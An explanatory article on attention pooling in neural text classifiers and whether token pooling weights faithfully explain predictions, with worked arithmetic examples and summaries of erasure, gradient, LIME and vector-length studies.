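# Whether the token weights of a pooling layer explain what a model attends to

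## What are pooling weights, and why are they read as explanations?

A pooling layer in a neural network combines many vectors (lists of numbers, often several hundred long) into one. When a network processes language, software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The encoder, the main body of the network, then computes one vector for each token position, called the position's hidden state. A review of 200 tokens yields 200 hidden states, but a classifier that labels the review positive or negative needs a single input of fixed length, as does a search engine that ranks documents by their similarity to a query. Mantri, Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improved Sentence Representations using Token Graphs*, call the reduction to one vector a critical step for nearly all tasks that concern whole sentences.

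Many pooling layers perform this reduction by taking a weighted average of the hidden states. The pooling weights are the weights in this average, which are never negative and sum to one. Because each token has one weight, a reader can shade each word of the text by its weight. The resulting heatmap looks like a record of the words that the network relied on, but researchers have disputed since 2019 whether it is.

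### Ways of pooling

Four kinds of pooling are common, and they differ in what weight, if any, they give to a token.

| Pooling | Pooled vector | Weight on each of n tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average of all hidden states | 1/n |
| First-token or last-token | The hidden state at one fixed position | 1 at that position, 0 elsewhere |
| Max | For each coordinate, the largest value at any position | No single weight per token |
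| Attention | A weighted average, with weights computed from the hidden states | Between 0 and 1, different for every text |

Of the four pooling methods, only attention pooling produces a heatmap that carries information about a particular text. Mean pooling, for example, would give every word the same shade.

Designers choose among pooling methods mostly for accuracy. BERT, an encoder Google released in 2018, puts a special marker at the front of each text and trains the marker's hidden state to stand for the whole sequence. That state represents sentences poorly without further training, according to a review by Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025), *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, and plain averaging became more popular. Last-token pooling suits causal models, in which each position receives information only from the positions before it. *Small Heads,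 Strong Decisions* (2026) points out that only the last token in such a model has received the whole input, and that an average mixes in hidden states that reflect only the beginning of the text.

Mean pooling has a different weakness. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that it dilutes a signal present in only a few tokens, while max pooling preserves such a signal but is more sensitive to outliers. In *Pool Me Wisely* (2025), Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues describe the dilution mathematically by deriving bounds on how strongly a small change in the input can affect the pooled vector. The pooling factor in these bounds is 1/√n for an average over n tokens and 1 for a single token, so averaging smooths out individual tokens more as the text grows.

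Attention pooling is meant to solve this problem by giving the few relevant tokens a large share, but it does not reliably outperform simpler methods. Mantri and colleagues compared pooling methods on top of language models whose parameters they left unchanged. On a standard test of sentiment in film reviews, replacing mean pooling with learned weights raised accuracy from 82.9% to 87.7% with BERT, but lowered it from 73.9% to 59.9% with TinyLlama, a small causal model. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025) found in *EmbeddingGemma* that mean pooling scored 53.6 on a large multilingual benchmark of text embeddings, averaged over types of task, while first-token, last-token and attention pooling scored between 52.6 and 53.1. Choosing a model because it has weights to display can therefore mean accepting lower accuracy, so it matters in practice whether those weights are useful.

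### The arithmetic of attention pooling

Write h₁ to hₙ for the hidden states of a text with n tokens. Attention pooling first gives each of them a score:

sᵢ = v · tanh(W hᵢ + b)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, a single number. W is a matrix, a grid of learned numbers that multiplies the hidden state hᵢ, and b is a learned vector added to the result. The function tanh squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies each entry of the learned vector v by the corresponding entry of the squeezed vector and adds up the products. A simpler version drops the matrix and uses sᵢ = q · hᵢ, where q is a learned vector called the query. In both versions the learned numbers are the same at every position and for every text, so scores differ only because hidden states differ.

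A function called softmax then converts the scores into weights:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The exponential exp makes every score positive, and division by the total makes the results sum to one. The pooled vector z is the weighted sum

z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

and a linear classifier turns it into an output, for instance the probability that a review is positive:

y = σ(u · z + c)

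The vector u and the number c are also learned, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all the learned quantities together to bring y closer to the correct labels.

For example, a text might have three tokens, "a", "dreadful" and "film", with scores 0, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the hidden states are (1, 0) for "a", (−2, 1) for "dreadful" and (0, 2) for "film", the pooled vector is about (−1.24, 1.15). With u = (2, 0.5) and c = 0, the classifier computes −1.90, which σ converts to a probability of 0.13. The network labels the text negative, and a heatmap would show "dreadful" in the darkest shade.

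Three properties of softmax affect how to read such a heatmap. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all three scores leaves the weights unchanged. The weights must also sum to one, so the tokens of a text with nothing relevant in it still share a total weight of one. Finally, each token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores. Adding a fourth token with a score of 2 would lower the weight of "dreadful" from 0.67 to 0.40, even though the score of "dreadful" would stay the same.

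The formula also includes simpler kinds of pooling as limiting cases. Equal scores give every token the weight 1/n, which is mean pooling. When one score is far above the rest, pooling nearly selects a single token. Max pooling fits the formula less well because each coordinate of its result may come from a different token. In *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*, Brothers (2025) writes max pooling as a weighted sum with a separate weight for every coordinate.

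### Pooling weights and self-attention

The word "attention" also names a mechanism inside the encoder, whose weights are easy to confuse with pooling weights. Most current encoders are transformers, networks built from layers in which every position takes in information from other positions through self-attention. The layer compares the query vector of each position i with the key vector of every position j. A softmax turns these comparisons into weights, and the new vector for position i is a weighted sum over all positions. Each of the n positions has its own n weights, so together the weights form an n-by-n matrix. Each layer computes several such matrices in parallel, one for every "attention head".

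For a text of 20 tokens, attention pooling in its basic form yields 20 weights. Self-attention in a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads yields 144 matrices of 400 weights each, or 57,600 in all. Reducing these to one number per token requires choosing which layers and heads to use and how to combine them. *PoolBench* (2026), a comparison of 19 pooling rules, includes one that averages the self-attention weight flowing to each token at one layer over all heads, rescales it, and uses the result as pooling weights. That rule uses weights learned for another purpose and trains no scoring function for pooling. First-token and last-token pooling assign a weight of 1 to one token and 0 to the rest by design, so any informative heatmap for such a model must come from self-attention or some other method.

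Findings about pooling weights do not necessarily apply to self-attention weights, or the reverse, mainly because the two sit at different places in the network. A pooling weight multiplies a hidden state just before the classifier, so if the classifier is linear, one can work out the weight's effect on the output by hand. A self-attention weight affects another hidden state. The layer then adds the position's previous vector, rescales the sum and transforms it further. Later layers repeat these steps, so a large weight in an early layer may have little effect on the output.

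*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the dispute, describes an argument about attention over a single text that does not hold for self-attention. Vashishth and colleagues had argued that in tasks such as sentiment classification, attention works like a gate that scales signals up or down, so its weights do not explain the model's reasoning. The survey also reports that some attention heads in BERT follow grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its direct object. This is evidence about how the encoder behaves in general, but it does not settle why a classifier labelled a particular review negative.

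The literature's vocabulary adds to the confusion, because one of the best-known papers on attention pooling calls its method "self-attention". *Enhancing Sentence Embedding with Generalized Pooling* (2018) had to distinguish a "self-attention network" from "self-attention pooling".

### How the weights came to serve as explanations

The weighted sum came from machine translation and was not originally meant as an explanation. Earlier translation networks compressed a whole source sentence into one vector and did badly on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead computed a new weighted average of the source hidden states for each word of the translation. They plotted the weights for English-to-French translations and took the plots to show which source positions the network had treated as more important.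 When the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", two words further along. The weight for the article in "l'homme" fell on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of a French article depends on the noun.

A reader who knows both languages can check such a plot against which words translate which. This check was no longer possible when the method was applied to classification. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, used the tanh formula above to pool words into sentence vectors, and again to pool sentence vectors into a document vector. A classifier produces no translated word whose state could guide the scoring, so they used a learned vector instead and likened it to a fixed question, "what is the informative word". They called the resulting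 weight an importance weight and wrote that attention gives insight into which words and sentences contribute to the decision.

Their evidence consisted partly of heatmaps, in which words such as "delicious" and "terrible" stood out. Each word's shade showed its weight multiplied by the square root of its sentence's weight, rather than its raw weight, to keep important words visible in unimportant sentences. Yang and colleagues also plotted the weights of individual words across restaurant reviews. The weight of "good" tended to be low in one-star reviews and rose with the rating, and "bad" followed the opposite pattern. So the weights depended on context, as intended. But the hidden states of a trained model may already reflect the overall tone of a review, and weights computed from them could track the rating without having much effect on the prediction. The accuracy results are also some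 reason for caution. Learned weights beat plain averaging on all six datasets, but only by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points, so a model without learned weights achieved nearly the same accuracy.

Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*, went further and presented interpretability as a benefit of the design. The paper calls attention pooling "self-attention". Its model computes several sets of weights for each sentence, so that each set can pick out a different aspect, and outputs a matrix with one pooled vector per set. A reader can draw a heatmap for each set or add the sets up into a single heatmap. Lin and colleagues called the interpretation straightforward because each weight corresponds to how much a token's hidden state adds to the embedding. They also trained the model with a penalty that discourages overlap between the sets and pushes each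 set towards as few words as possible, so some of the sharpness of the resulting heatmaps comes from the penalty.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) wrote in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", at least for tasks in which the model aligns inputs with outputs, such as translation and summarization. Critics later quoted this sentence more often than any other. The paper itself proposed a different method, erasing parts of the input or of the network's internal vectors and measuring the effect, and recommended it also for tasks that attention does not fit well. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, cited the sentence as a summary of the common view in the field but left out the limitation.

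By the time Jain and Wallace wrote, the claim that a model's weights explain its decisions had spread well beyond translation. For example, *"Attention" for Detecting Unreliable News in the Information Age* (2017) recommended the network of Yang and colleagues for news classification because its weights offered insight into the decision process, which black-box methods do not. Jain and Wallace identified the assumption behind such statements, that the inputs with high weights are responsible for the output, and said that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally tested it.

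Attention pooling is still used in newer models. Text embedding models, which supply the vectors for search and clustering, mostly use mean or last-token pooling, but some, such as NV-Embed, have a learned attention layer. Attention pooling is also an option for probes, which are small classifiers that run on a language model's hidden states. Kramár, Engels and colleagues tested it for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

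Reading pooling weights as explanations is most established in pathology. A scanned tissue slide is too large to process whole, so software cuts it into hundreds to tens of thousands of patches, which serve as the tokens. The training labels apply only to whole slides. According to *ReaMIL* (2026), attention pooling replaced mean and max pooling as the standard in this field. Researchers then project the weights back onto the slide. *FOCUS* (2026) did this with a model for brain and spinal tissue examined during surgery, to check whether its predictions rested on medically meaningful regions. *GCE-MIL* (2026) objects that this reuse conflates two goals, because training optimizes the weights for correct classification and not for the quality of the highlighted patches as evidence. The same objection applies to text. The weights may still be good evidence, but that needs a separate test.

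### Faithfulness and plausibility

To decide what such a test should measure, we need to distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

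The distinction applies to the early heatmaps. A heatmap that highlights "delicious" in a favourable restaurant review is plausible because people would have picked the same word, but a model that relied on something else could have produced the same heatmap. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgment should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They hold attention to the same standard even though the weights are a working part of the network. They treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more than others, and they think it should be tested like any other claim. They also warn against expecting a yes or no answer. Every explanation simplifies, so some input will always expose a mismatch, and it is more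 useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

Where the pooling weight goes, what the model takes from that position, and whether it mattered to the output are separate questions. The heatmap shows exactly where the weight goes for every text. In the three-token example, 0.67 of it falls on the position of "dreadful". The model takes a hidden state from that position, which may carry information about other words too. Bahdanau and colleagues had already described each of their hidden states as containing information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the nearby words.

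Whether the weight mattered depends on quantities that a heatmap doesn't show. Giving all three tokens equal weight in the example network would raise the probability of a positive review from 0.13 to 0.46, so the weights account for much of the network's confidence but not for its negative classification. Suppose instead that the three hidden states differed only in features that affect the scores but that the classifier ignores, so that u · hᵢ was the same for all three. The weights and heatmap could be the same as before, but changing the weights would not affect the output.

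## What does a weight leave out of a token's contribution?

When a linear classifier follows the pooling layer, we can derive exactly what a heatmap omits in a few lines of algebra. We assume for now that each hidden state carries information only about its own word. Most encoders also mix in information from other words, but weights can mislead even without this mixing.

### Weight, evidence and contribution

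Call the classifier's output before σ the score S. With c = 0, writing out the pooled vector z gives

S = u · (a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ) = a₁(u · h₁) + … + aₙ(u · hₙ)

Each token therefore affects the score S through its weight aᵢ and its evidence eᵢ = u · hᵢ, which the classifier computes from the token's hidden state hᵢ. The sign of eᵢ shows whether the evidence favours the positive or the negative class. The token's contribution is aᵢeᵢ, and the contributions add up to S. A heatmap shows only aᵢ, so it leaves out both the sign and the size of the evidence.

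Take the text "a dull film", with the following weights and evidence:

| Token | Weight | Evidence | Contribution | Score without the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | −2.13 |
| dull | 0.3 | −3.0 | −0.90 | +0.16 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.93 |

The contributions add up to −0.79, which corresponds to a probability of 0.31 that the review is positive, so the network labels it negative. The heatmap would show "a" in the darkest shade, although it contributes almost nothing and "dull" accounts for the decision. If "superb" replaced "dull", with the same weight but evidence of +3.0, the heatmap would look the same, but the score would be +1.01.

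With more than two classes, the classifier has a separate vector u for each class. A token then makes a different contribution to each class's score but still has only one weight.

The last column of the table shows an erasure test. Without "dull", the remaining weights of 0.6 and 0.1 no longer sum to one, so softmax rescales them to 0.86 and 0.14. The score becomes +0.16 and the decision flips. Without "a", the weight of "dull" rises from 0.3 to 0.75 and the score falls to −2.13. The word "a" matters here because it takes up weight that would otherwise go mostly to "dull", and so dilutes the evidence from the rest of the text. In general, erasing token i changes the score by

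aᵢ / (1 − aᵢ) × (S − eᵢ)

S is the weighted average of all the evidence, so erasing a token has a large effect if its weight is large and its evidence is far from S. If its evidence equals S, erasing it doesn't change S, whatever its weight.

Contribution and erasure therefore rank the tokens differently. "Dull" has the largest contribution by size, far ahead of "a", but erasing "a" changes the score most, by 1.34 compared with 0.95 for "dull". Erasing "dull" still changes the probability more, by 0.23 compared with 0.21 for "a", because σ flattens out at extreme scores. All three rankings are valid. A contribution is part of the score the network computed for this text, while erasure compares that score with the score for a different text. Anyone who tests weights against "importance" has to choose among these measures, and the choice can affect the result.

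*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) applies the same product to language models, scoring each position by its attention weight times the part of the attention head's output that points towards the answer. It proves that scoring by weight alone is the special case in which every position supplies the same output. In a pooling layer, contributions are therefore exactly proportional to weights only when every token supplies equal evidence, and in that case, as noted earlier, changing the weights does not affect the output.

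### Weights, gradients and LIME on the same classifier

The contribution formula suggests that explanations that account for the classifier should differ from the weights in predictable ways. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) works out these differences for a small sentiment classifier. The network has one multi-head attention layer, followed by a linear classifier that uses only the output at a marker added to the text. Because there is only one layer, the marker's query is the same for every text, so each head works like attention pooling with a fixed query q.

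They compared the weights with two kinds of explanation applied to a network after training. A gradient measures how strongly the score responds to a very small change in a token's input vector. LIME replaces random sets of words with a placeholder for unknown words and records the network's outputs. It then fits a linear model to predict those outputs based on which words remain, and uses each word's coefficient as its importance.

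The table below gives their expressions for a network with one head. It leaves out a scaling constant and the matrices that turn each input vector into a key, which determines the vector's weight, and a value, which enters the average.

| Explanation | Expression for token i | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | aᵢ | The token's share of the average |
| Gradient | aᵢu + aᵢ(eᵢ − S)q | The effect of a small change in the token, through both its evidence and its weight |
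| LIME | about 3/2 × (aᵢeᵢ − a′ᵢe′ᵢ) | The token's contribution compared with that of the placeholder |

In the last row, a′ᵢ and e′ᵢ are the weight and evidence that the placeholder would have at the same position. With several heads, the gradient and LIME expressions are averages over heads. For the weights, users have to choose between the average and the maximum over heads, and the two can produce very different heatmaps.

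The gradient has one term for the change in a token's evidence and another for the change in its weight, because changing the token's vector can alter both. The weight term contains the same difference between evidence and average as the erasure formula, so giving a token more weight raises the score only if its evidence is above the average. Both terms are multiplied by aᵢ, which partly explains why weights and gradients often correlate. Lopardo and colleagues caution that this may not hold in deeper networks.

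A gradient is also a vector, so users must reduce it to one number per token. Taking its length discards the sign, as the weights do. Gradient times input, which takes the dot product of the gradient and the token's input vector, can give a negative number.

The LIME expression comes closest to the contribution. If a token gives the classifier no evidence, its weight drops out of the expression, however large it is. The result depends on the placeholder, though, because a word that contributes as much as the placeholder gets an importance near zero. The expression also has no term for dilution. It applies to long texts, where replacing one word hardly changes the weights of the others, and would be a poor guide to a text as short as "a dull film". The proof also assumes that no word occurs twice, but the expression still matched LIME's output well on reviews with repeated words.

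For one review in the paper, all the methods gave the word "questionable" high importance, but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as negative. The weights ranked "popular" first, which no other method did.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more insight than the weights because both methods account for the later parts of the network. The algebra supports this for a single layer with nothing nonlinear after the attention, but there one can compute the contributions directly, without either method. Gradients and LIME are more useful for deeper networks, where no such simple formula exists, but the proofs don't cover those networks.

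### Heavy tokens that count against the prediction

A dark word in a heatmap may be evidence against the prediction, though people easily take it as a reason for it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often this mismatch occurs in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. Their test removes the token that an explanation ranks highest. If the explanation gave that token a positive value, the network's confidence in its prediction should fall, and a rise counts as a violation. They ran the test on nine datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment analysis, topic classification and questions about images, and averaged the results over three ways of removing a token.

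| Explanation | Violations, other attention models | Violations, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Weight | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Weight × vector length | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Weight × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

The first column of results is more relevant to pooling because most of those models apply attention to the hidden states of a simpler encoder. Removing the token with the largest weight made the network more confident in nearly a third of cases. For transformers, Liu and colleagues used self-attention weights from the last layer, which performed barely better than random values.

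Multiplying the weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight helped most, and the contribution formula explains why. If the classifier is linear and we treat each weight as free to change independently, that gradient is the evidence eᵢ, so the product is the token's contribution.

Liu and colleagues' breakdown suggests that the size of a token's evidence matters about as much as its sign, although they attribute the violations of raw weights mainly to the weights' lack of a sign. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, weights alone had a violation rate of 31%. Adding only the sign of the gradient reduced it to 16%, adding only its size reduced it to 15%, and adding both reduced it to 2%. On news articles, the rate was 7% with size and 18% with sign. Size helps even without the sign because it moves heavily weighted tokens with little evidence out of first place.

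A violation also does not prove that the removed token counted against the prediction. In "a dull film", removing "a" raises the network's confidence in the negative label from 0.69 to 0.89. Confidence would still rise, from 0.71 to 0.89, if the evidence of "a" were −0.1 and so slightly favoured the negative label. The rise occurs because "a" dilutes the evidence from the other tokens, and removing it gives them its weight. At least one of the removal methods, deleting the token outright, redistributes weight in this way. The test therefore shows that the top token often fails to support the prediction as a reader would assume, but some of those tokens may be neutral.

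### Short vectors under large weights

Even without a classifier to determine the sign of a token's effect, the length of its hidden state limits the size of that effect. The evidence u · hᵢ is at most the length of u times the length of hᵢ in absolute value, so a token with a very short vector contributes little even if its weight is large.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to self-attention in BERT, where the weights multiply transformed versions of the tokens' vectors. They measured the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone, using 992 Wikipedia passages, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*.

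Their main finding concerns the separator token, which BERT's input format places after each segment of text. Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that many heads give this token very large weights, but that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's transformed vectors are short, and shortest where the weights are largest. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The separator's large weights and short vectors largely cancel out, so a head that gives it most of the weight collects little information from any token, although a heatmap of the weights would make the separator look like a major source.

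Transformed vectors also tended to be longer for words that were rarer in BERT's training data, with a rank correlation of 0.75. For weights, the correlation was 0.06. BERT thus reduces the contribution of common words mostly through their vectors, which a heatmap does not show.

For translation, Kobayashi and colleagues checked their measure against human judgments of which German word corresponds to which English word. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% when they matched words by weight and 25.0% by the length of the weighted vector. This moderate gain fits the finding that a token's weight and the length of its unweighted vector offset each other mainly for a few special tokens.

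Current models show the same pattern in attention sinks, tokens that receive large weights regardless of their meaning. In language models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma families, *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the vectors at sinks are three to ten times shorter than typical ones. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studied models that process images together with text. In those with full attention, sinks among the image patches received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image, but their combined contribution was only 3% to 16% as long as the output.

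However, short vectors can still matter. *Contribution Weights* (2026) examined the first token of a text, a common sink, in a Llama model with eight billion parameters. That token's vector points away from those of meaningful tokens, and the model predicted text worse and worse as the experimenters shrank the vector towards zero. By contrast, removing the image sinks from one of the image models did not change its answers on a visual benchmark, possibly because a sink in the text points in nearly the same direction and still supplies the component in that direction without them.

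Direction matters for pooling too. A long vector at a right angle to u contributes nothing, and length alone cannot distinguish support from opposition. This may be why multiplying weights by vector length reduced violations only slightly in Liu and colleagues' test. With a linear classifier, there is little reason to use length alone, since computing the evidence itself takes just one more multiplication.

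### When training aligns weights with evidence

The formula does not require heavily weighted tokens to carry strong evidence, but training may lead them to. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, analysed how weight and evidence develop together during training. In their main model, each word's hidden state is its learned vector, so a word carries the same evidence, which they call its polarity score, in every text. Its attention score, from which softmax computes the weight, is also the same in every text.

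During training, a word that supports the correct label more strongly than the rest of its text tends to gain attention, because shifting weight to it improves the prediction. Words that occur mostly in one class should therefore end up with strong evidence and high attention scores, and words equally common in both classes with weak evidence and low scores. Sun and Lu found this pattern on film reviews and newsgroup posts, but it depended on the scaling factor, which divides all attention scores before the softmax.

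With a scaling factor of 10, positive and negative words generally had higher attention scores than neutral ones. With a factor of 100, positive words in a set of short film reviews scored lower than neutral words, so the scores no longer indicated which words mattered. A large factor makes the weights nearly equal, so the network works almost like mean pooling and relies on strong evidence from individual words instead. Raising the factor from 10 to 100 hardly changed accuracy, which went from 82.2% to 81.2% on the short reviews and from 89.2% to 89.3% on longer ones, so good accuracy does not show that the weights are informative.

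Sun and Lu also recommend looking at attention scores instead of weights, because a weight only compares a token with the others in its text. In the text "is this progress", all three words had negative scores, and "progress" got the largest weight because its score was the least negative.

Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) make the best theoretical case for the weights in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*. They study almost the same model, with one layer of attention over learned word vectors and a linear classifier whose vector u stays fixed during training. For each token, they define d as its number of occurrences in positive texts minus its number in negative texts, divided by the total number of tokens in the dataset. They prove that a single training step changes each token's vector by a multiple of u proportional to d, plus a small error. The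 token's evidence then reflects how much more often it occurs in one class than in the other.

The second part of the proof holds the token vectors fixed and trains only the query. It assumes that every text contains exactly one informative token, which occurs in only one class, and that all other tokens are equally common in both classes. The query then grows without limit, so softmax gets closer and closer to selecting only the tokens with the highest attention score. If the query's direction converges, these tokens include the informative one in every text, but they may also include irrelevant tokens unless a further condition holds.

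These assumptions are far from practice, because real texts contain many partly informative words and the theorem's conditions require more than 10¹²⁰ entries per vector for 100 texts of 10 tokens each. Support for the claim in real models therefore comes from the experiments, in which Wu and colleagues trained all parameters on film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp. They compared each token's evidence and attention score with the difference between its counts in positive and negative reviews, this time divided by its total count. Evidence rose with this difference and attention scores rose with its absolute value, so a token typical of either class received more weight than a neutral one. A model with two layers showed a similar pattern.

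*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) reports a compatible result for inputs where only a few tokens carry a signal. After two training steps, the query already points towards the signal, and it does so more closely with more training data.

Where this pattern holds, ranking tokens by weight gives roughly the same order as ranking them by the size of their contributions, although the weights still don't show the sign of each contribution. But the frequencies describe words across a whole dataset, not their role in one text. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover relations between tokens, such as the effect of "not" on "good". Before training on the real reviews, they also removed punctuation, stop words (very common words such as "a" and "of") and tokens that occurred fewer than 50 times. The experiments therefore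 could not show whether a word like "a" would have received a large weight.

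## Do the most heavily weighted tokens drive the prediction?

Training can align weights with evidence when each hidden state reflects only its own word. Most classifiers have an encoder that mixes words together, so we have to measure whether their weights match the evidence. Two teams did this independently in 2019, using different methods. Both found that heavily weighted tokens tend to matter more than others, but that the weights rank tokens poorly by importance when the encoder is recurrent, which means it reads the text in order and carries information forward.

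### Weights against gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights show which words are responsible for an output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They trained attention-pooling models to classify film reviews, news, tweets about drug side effects and hospital discharge summaries of around 2,000 words. They also trained models for question answering and natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In these two tasks the query comes from the question or the second sentence, so it varies from text to text.

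Jain and Wallace's main encoder was a bidirectional long short-term memory network (BiLSTM). An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, with learned rules for what to retain and what to discard. A BiLSTM runs one LSTM forwards and another backwards and joins their summaries at each position into a hidden state, which can therefore hold information from any word in the text. For comparison, they also used what they called an averaging encoder, which passes each word's vector separately through one small layer. The pooling layer still used learned weights with this encoder.

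They compared the weights with two measures. The first was the size of each token's gradient, with the pooling weights held fixed. The second, leave-one-out, was how much the predicted probabilities changed when they deleted a token and ran the whole network again.

To compare two rankings of the same tokens, they used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of tokens:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

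Tau is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Without ties, a tau of 0.37 means the two measures order about 68% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. The table shows the average tau per text for five of the datasets. Where Jain and Wallace list two classes separately, the table gives the value for the first class, and the value for the second differs by at most 0.09.

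| Dataset | Weights and gradients, BiLSTM | Weights and gradients, averaging encoder | Weights and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Hospital records (diabetes or not) | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| CNN news questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

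With the BiLSTM, agreement was positive but weak, and on 20 Newsgroups it was close to chance. The correlation was statistically significant in nearly every IMDB review, but mostly because the reviews are long, and even a weak correlation is detectable with enough tokens.

The averaging encoder's figures are higher partly because its design makes each token's weight a factor in that token's gradient, as in the one-layer network of Lopardo and colleagues. As Jain and Wallace suspected, this link is weaker with a BiLSTM, because changing one word also alters the hidden states at other positions.

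They singled out the diabetes records as an exception. A few words in these records are near-certain signs of the diagnosis, and the weights seemed to behave more as a reader would expect. The correlations hardly show this, since tau was 0.38 for records with the diagnosis, about the same as for film reviews. The exception is clearer in their other experiments, where scrambling the weights changed many of the positive predictions.

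### Erasing one weight at a time

The encoder can spread a word's influence across many positions, so a correlation might be low because of the encoder rather than the weights. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, therefore used a less demanding test. They asked whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states entering the pooling layer by importance to the prediction, whatever those states contain.

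Their test sets a weight to zero, rescales the other weights so that they again sum to one, and reruns the classifier but not the encoder. This is the same erasure as in the "a dull film" example. Without the rescaling, the pooled vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training, and that alone might change the output.

Serrano and Smith applied the test to models that classified Yahoo Answers questions by topic and models that predicted ratings from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some models followed the hierarchical network of Yang and colleagues, and in these they erased only sentence weights. The others were flat, with a single set of weights over all words. They used three kinds of encoder with each design on each of the four datasets, for a total of 24 models.

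The first experiment compared the effect of erasing the largest weight in a text with that of erasing another weight chosen at random. Erasing the largest weight nearly always changed the predicted probabilities more, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were almost equal. This is evidence that heavily weighted tokens matter more to the prediction. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4.

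In the hierarchical models with a recurrent encoder, neither erasure changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. When only one did, it was usually the erasure of the largest weight.

An unchanged decision does not prove that the erased sentence was irrelevant. Suppose five sentences of a question all point to sport equally strongly. By the erasure formula, removing any one of them leaves the score unchanged, however large its weight. Serrano and Smith offer a similar explanation, but the result still surprised them because these models often pool ten sentences or fewer.

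### Erasing down the ranking

To deal with redundancy, Serrano and Smith erased weights cumulatively, starting with the largest and continuing down the ranking until the decision changed. If the weights rank hidden states well, erasing a few should change the decision. Ideally, one would compare the erased set with the smallest set that changes the decision, but a text with n hidden states has 2ⁿ subsets, too many to try.

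The ranking by weight is compared with three others: a random order, the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight. If erasing items in one of these orders regularly changes the decision with fewer erasures than erasing by weight, the weights do not rank the most important items first.

Erasing tokens in order of weight often took fewer erasures to change the prediction than erasing them in random order. Ranking them by gradient took fewer still, even though that ranking ignores how large each weight is. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures outnumbered those where the weight ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of these models, the gradient ranking needed fewer on more than half of all texts. Ranking by the product of weight and gradient often reduced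 the number slightly further.

This fits the results of Liu and colleagues, since the gradient with respect to a weight reflects evidence that the weight itself does not. A sentence that is evidence against the prediction can rank high by weight, even though erasing it strengthens the prediction.

The test also favours gradients by design, since they are computed from the same probability that has to fall. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their definition of importance is strict. One could expect the largest weights to mark the tokens that push hardest towards any class, including the losing ones. A ranking that did this well could still change decisions only after many removals.

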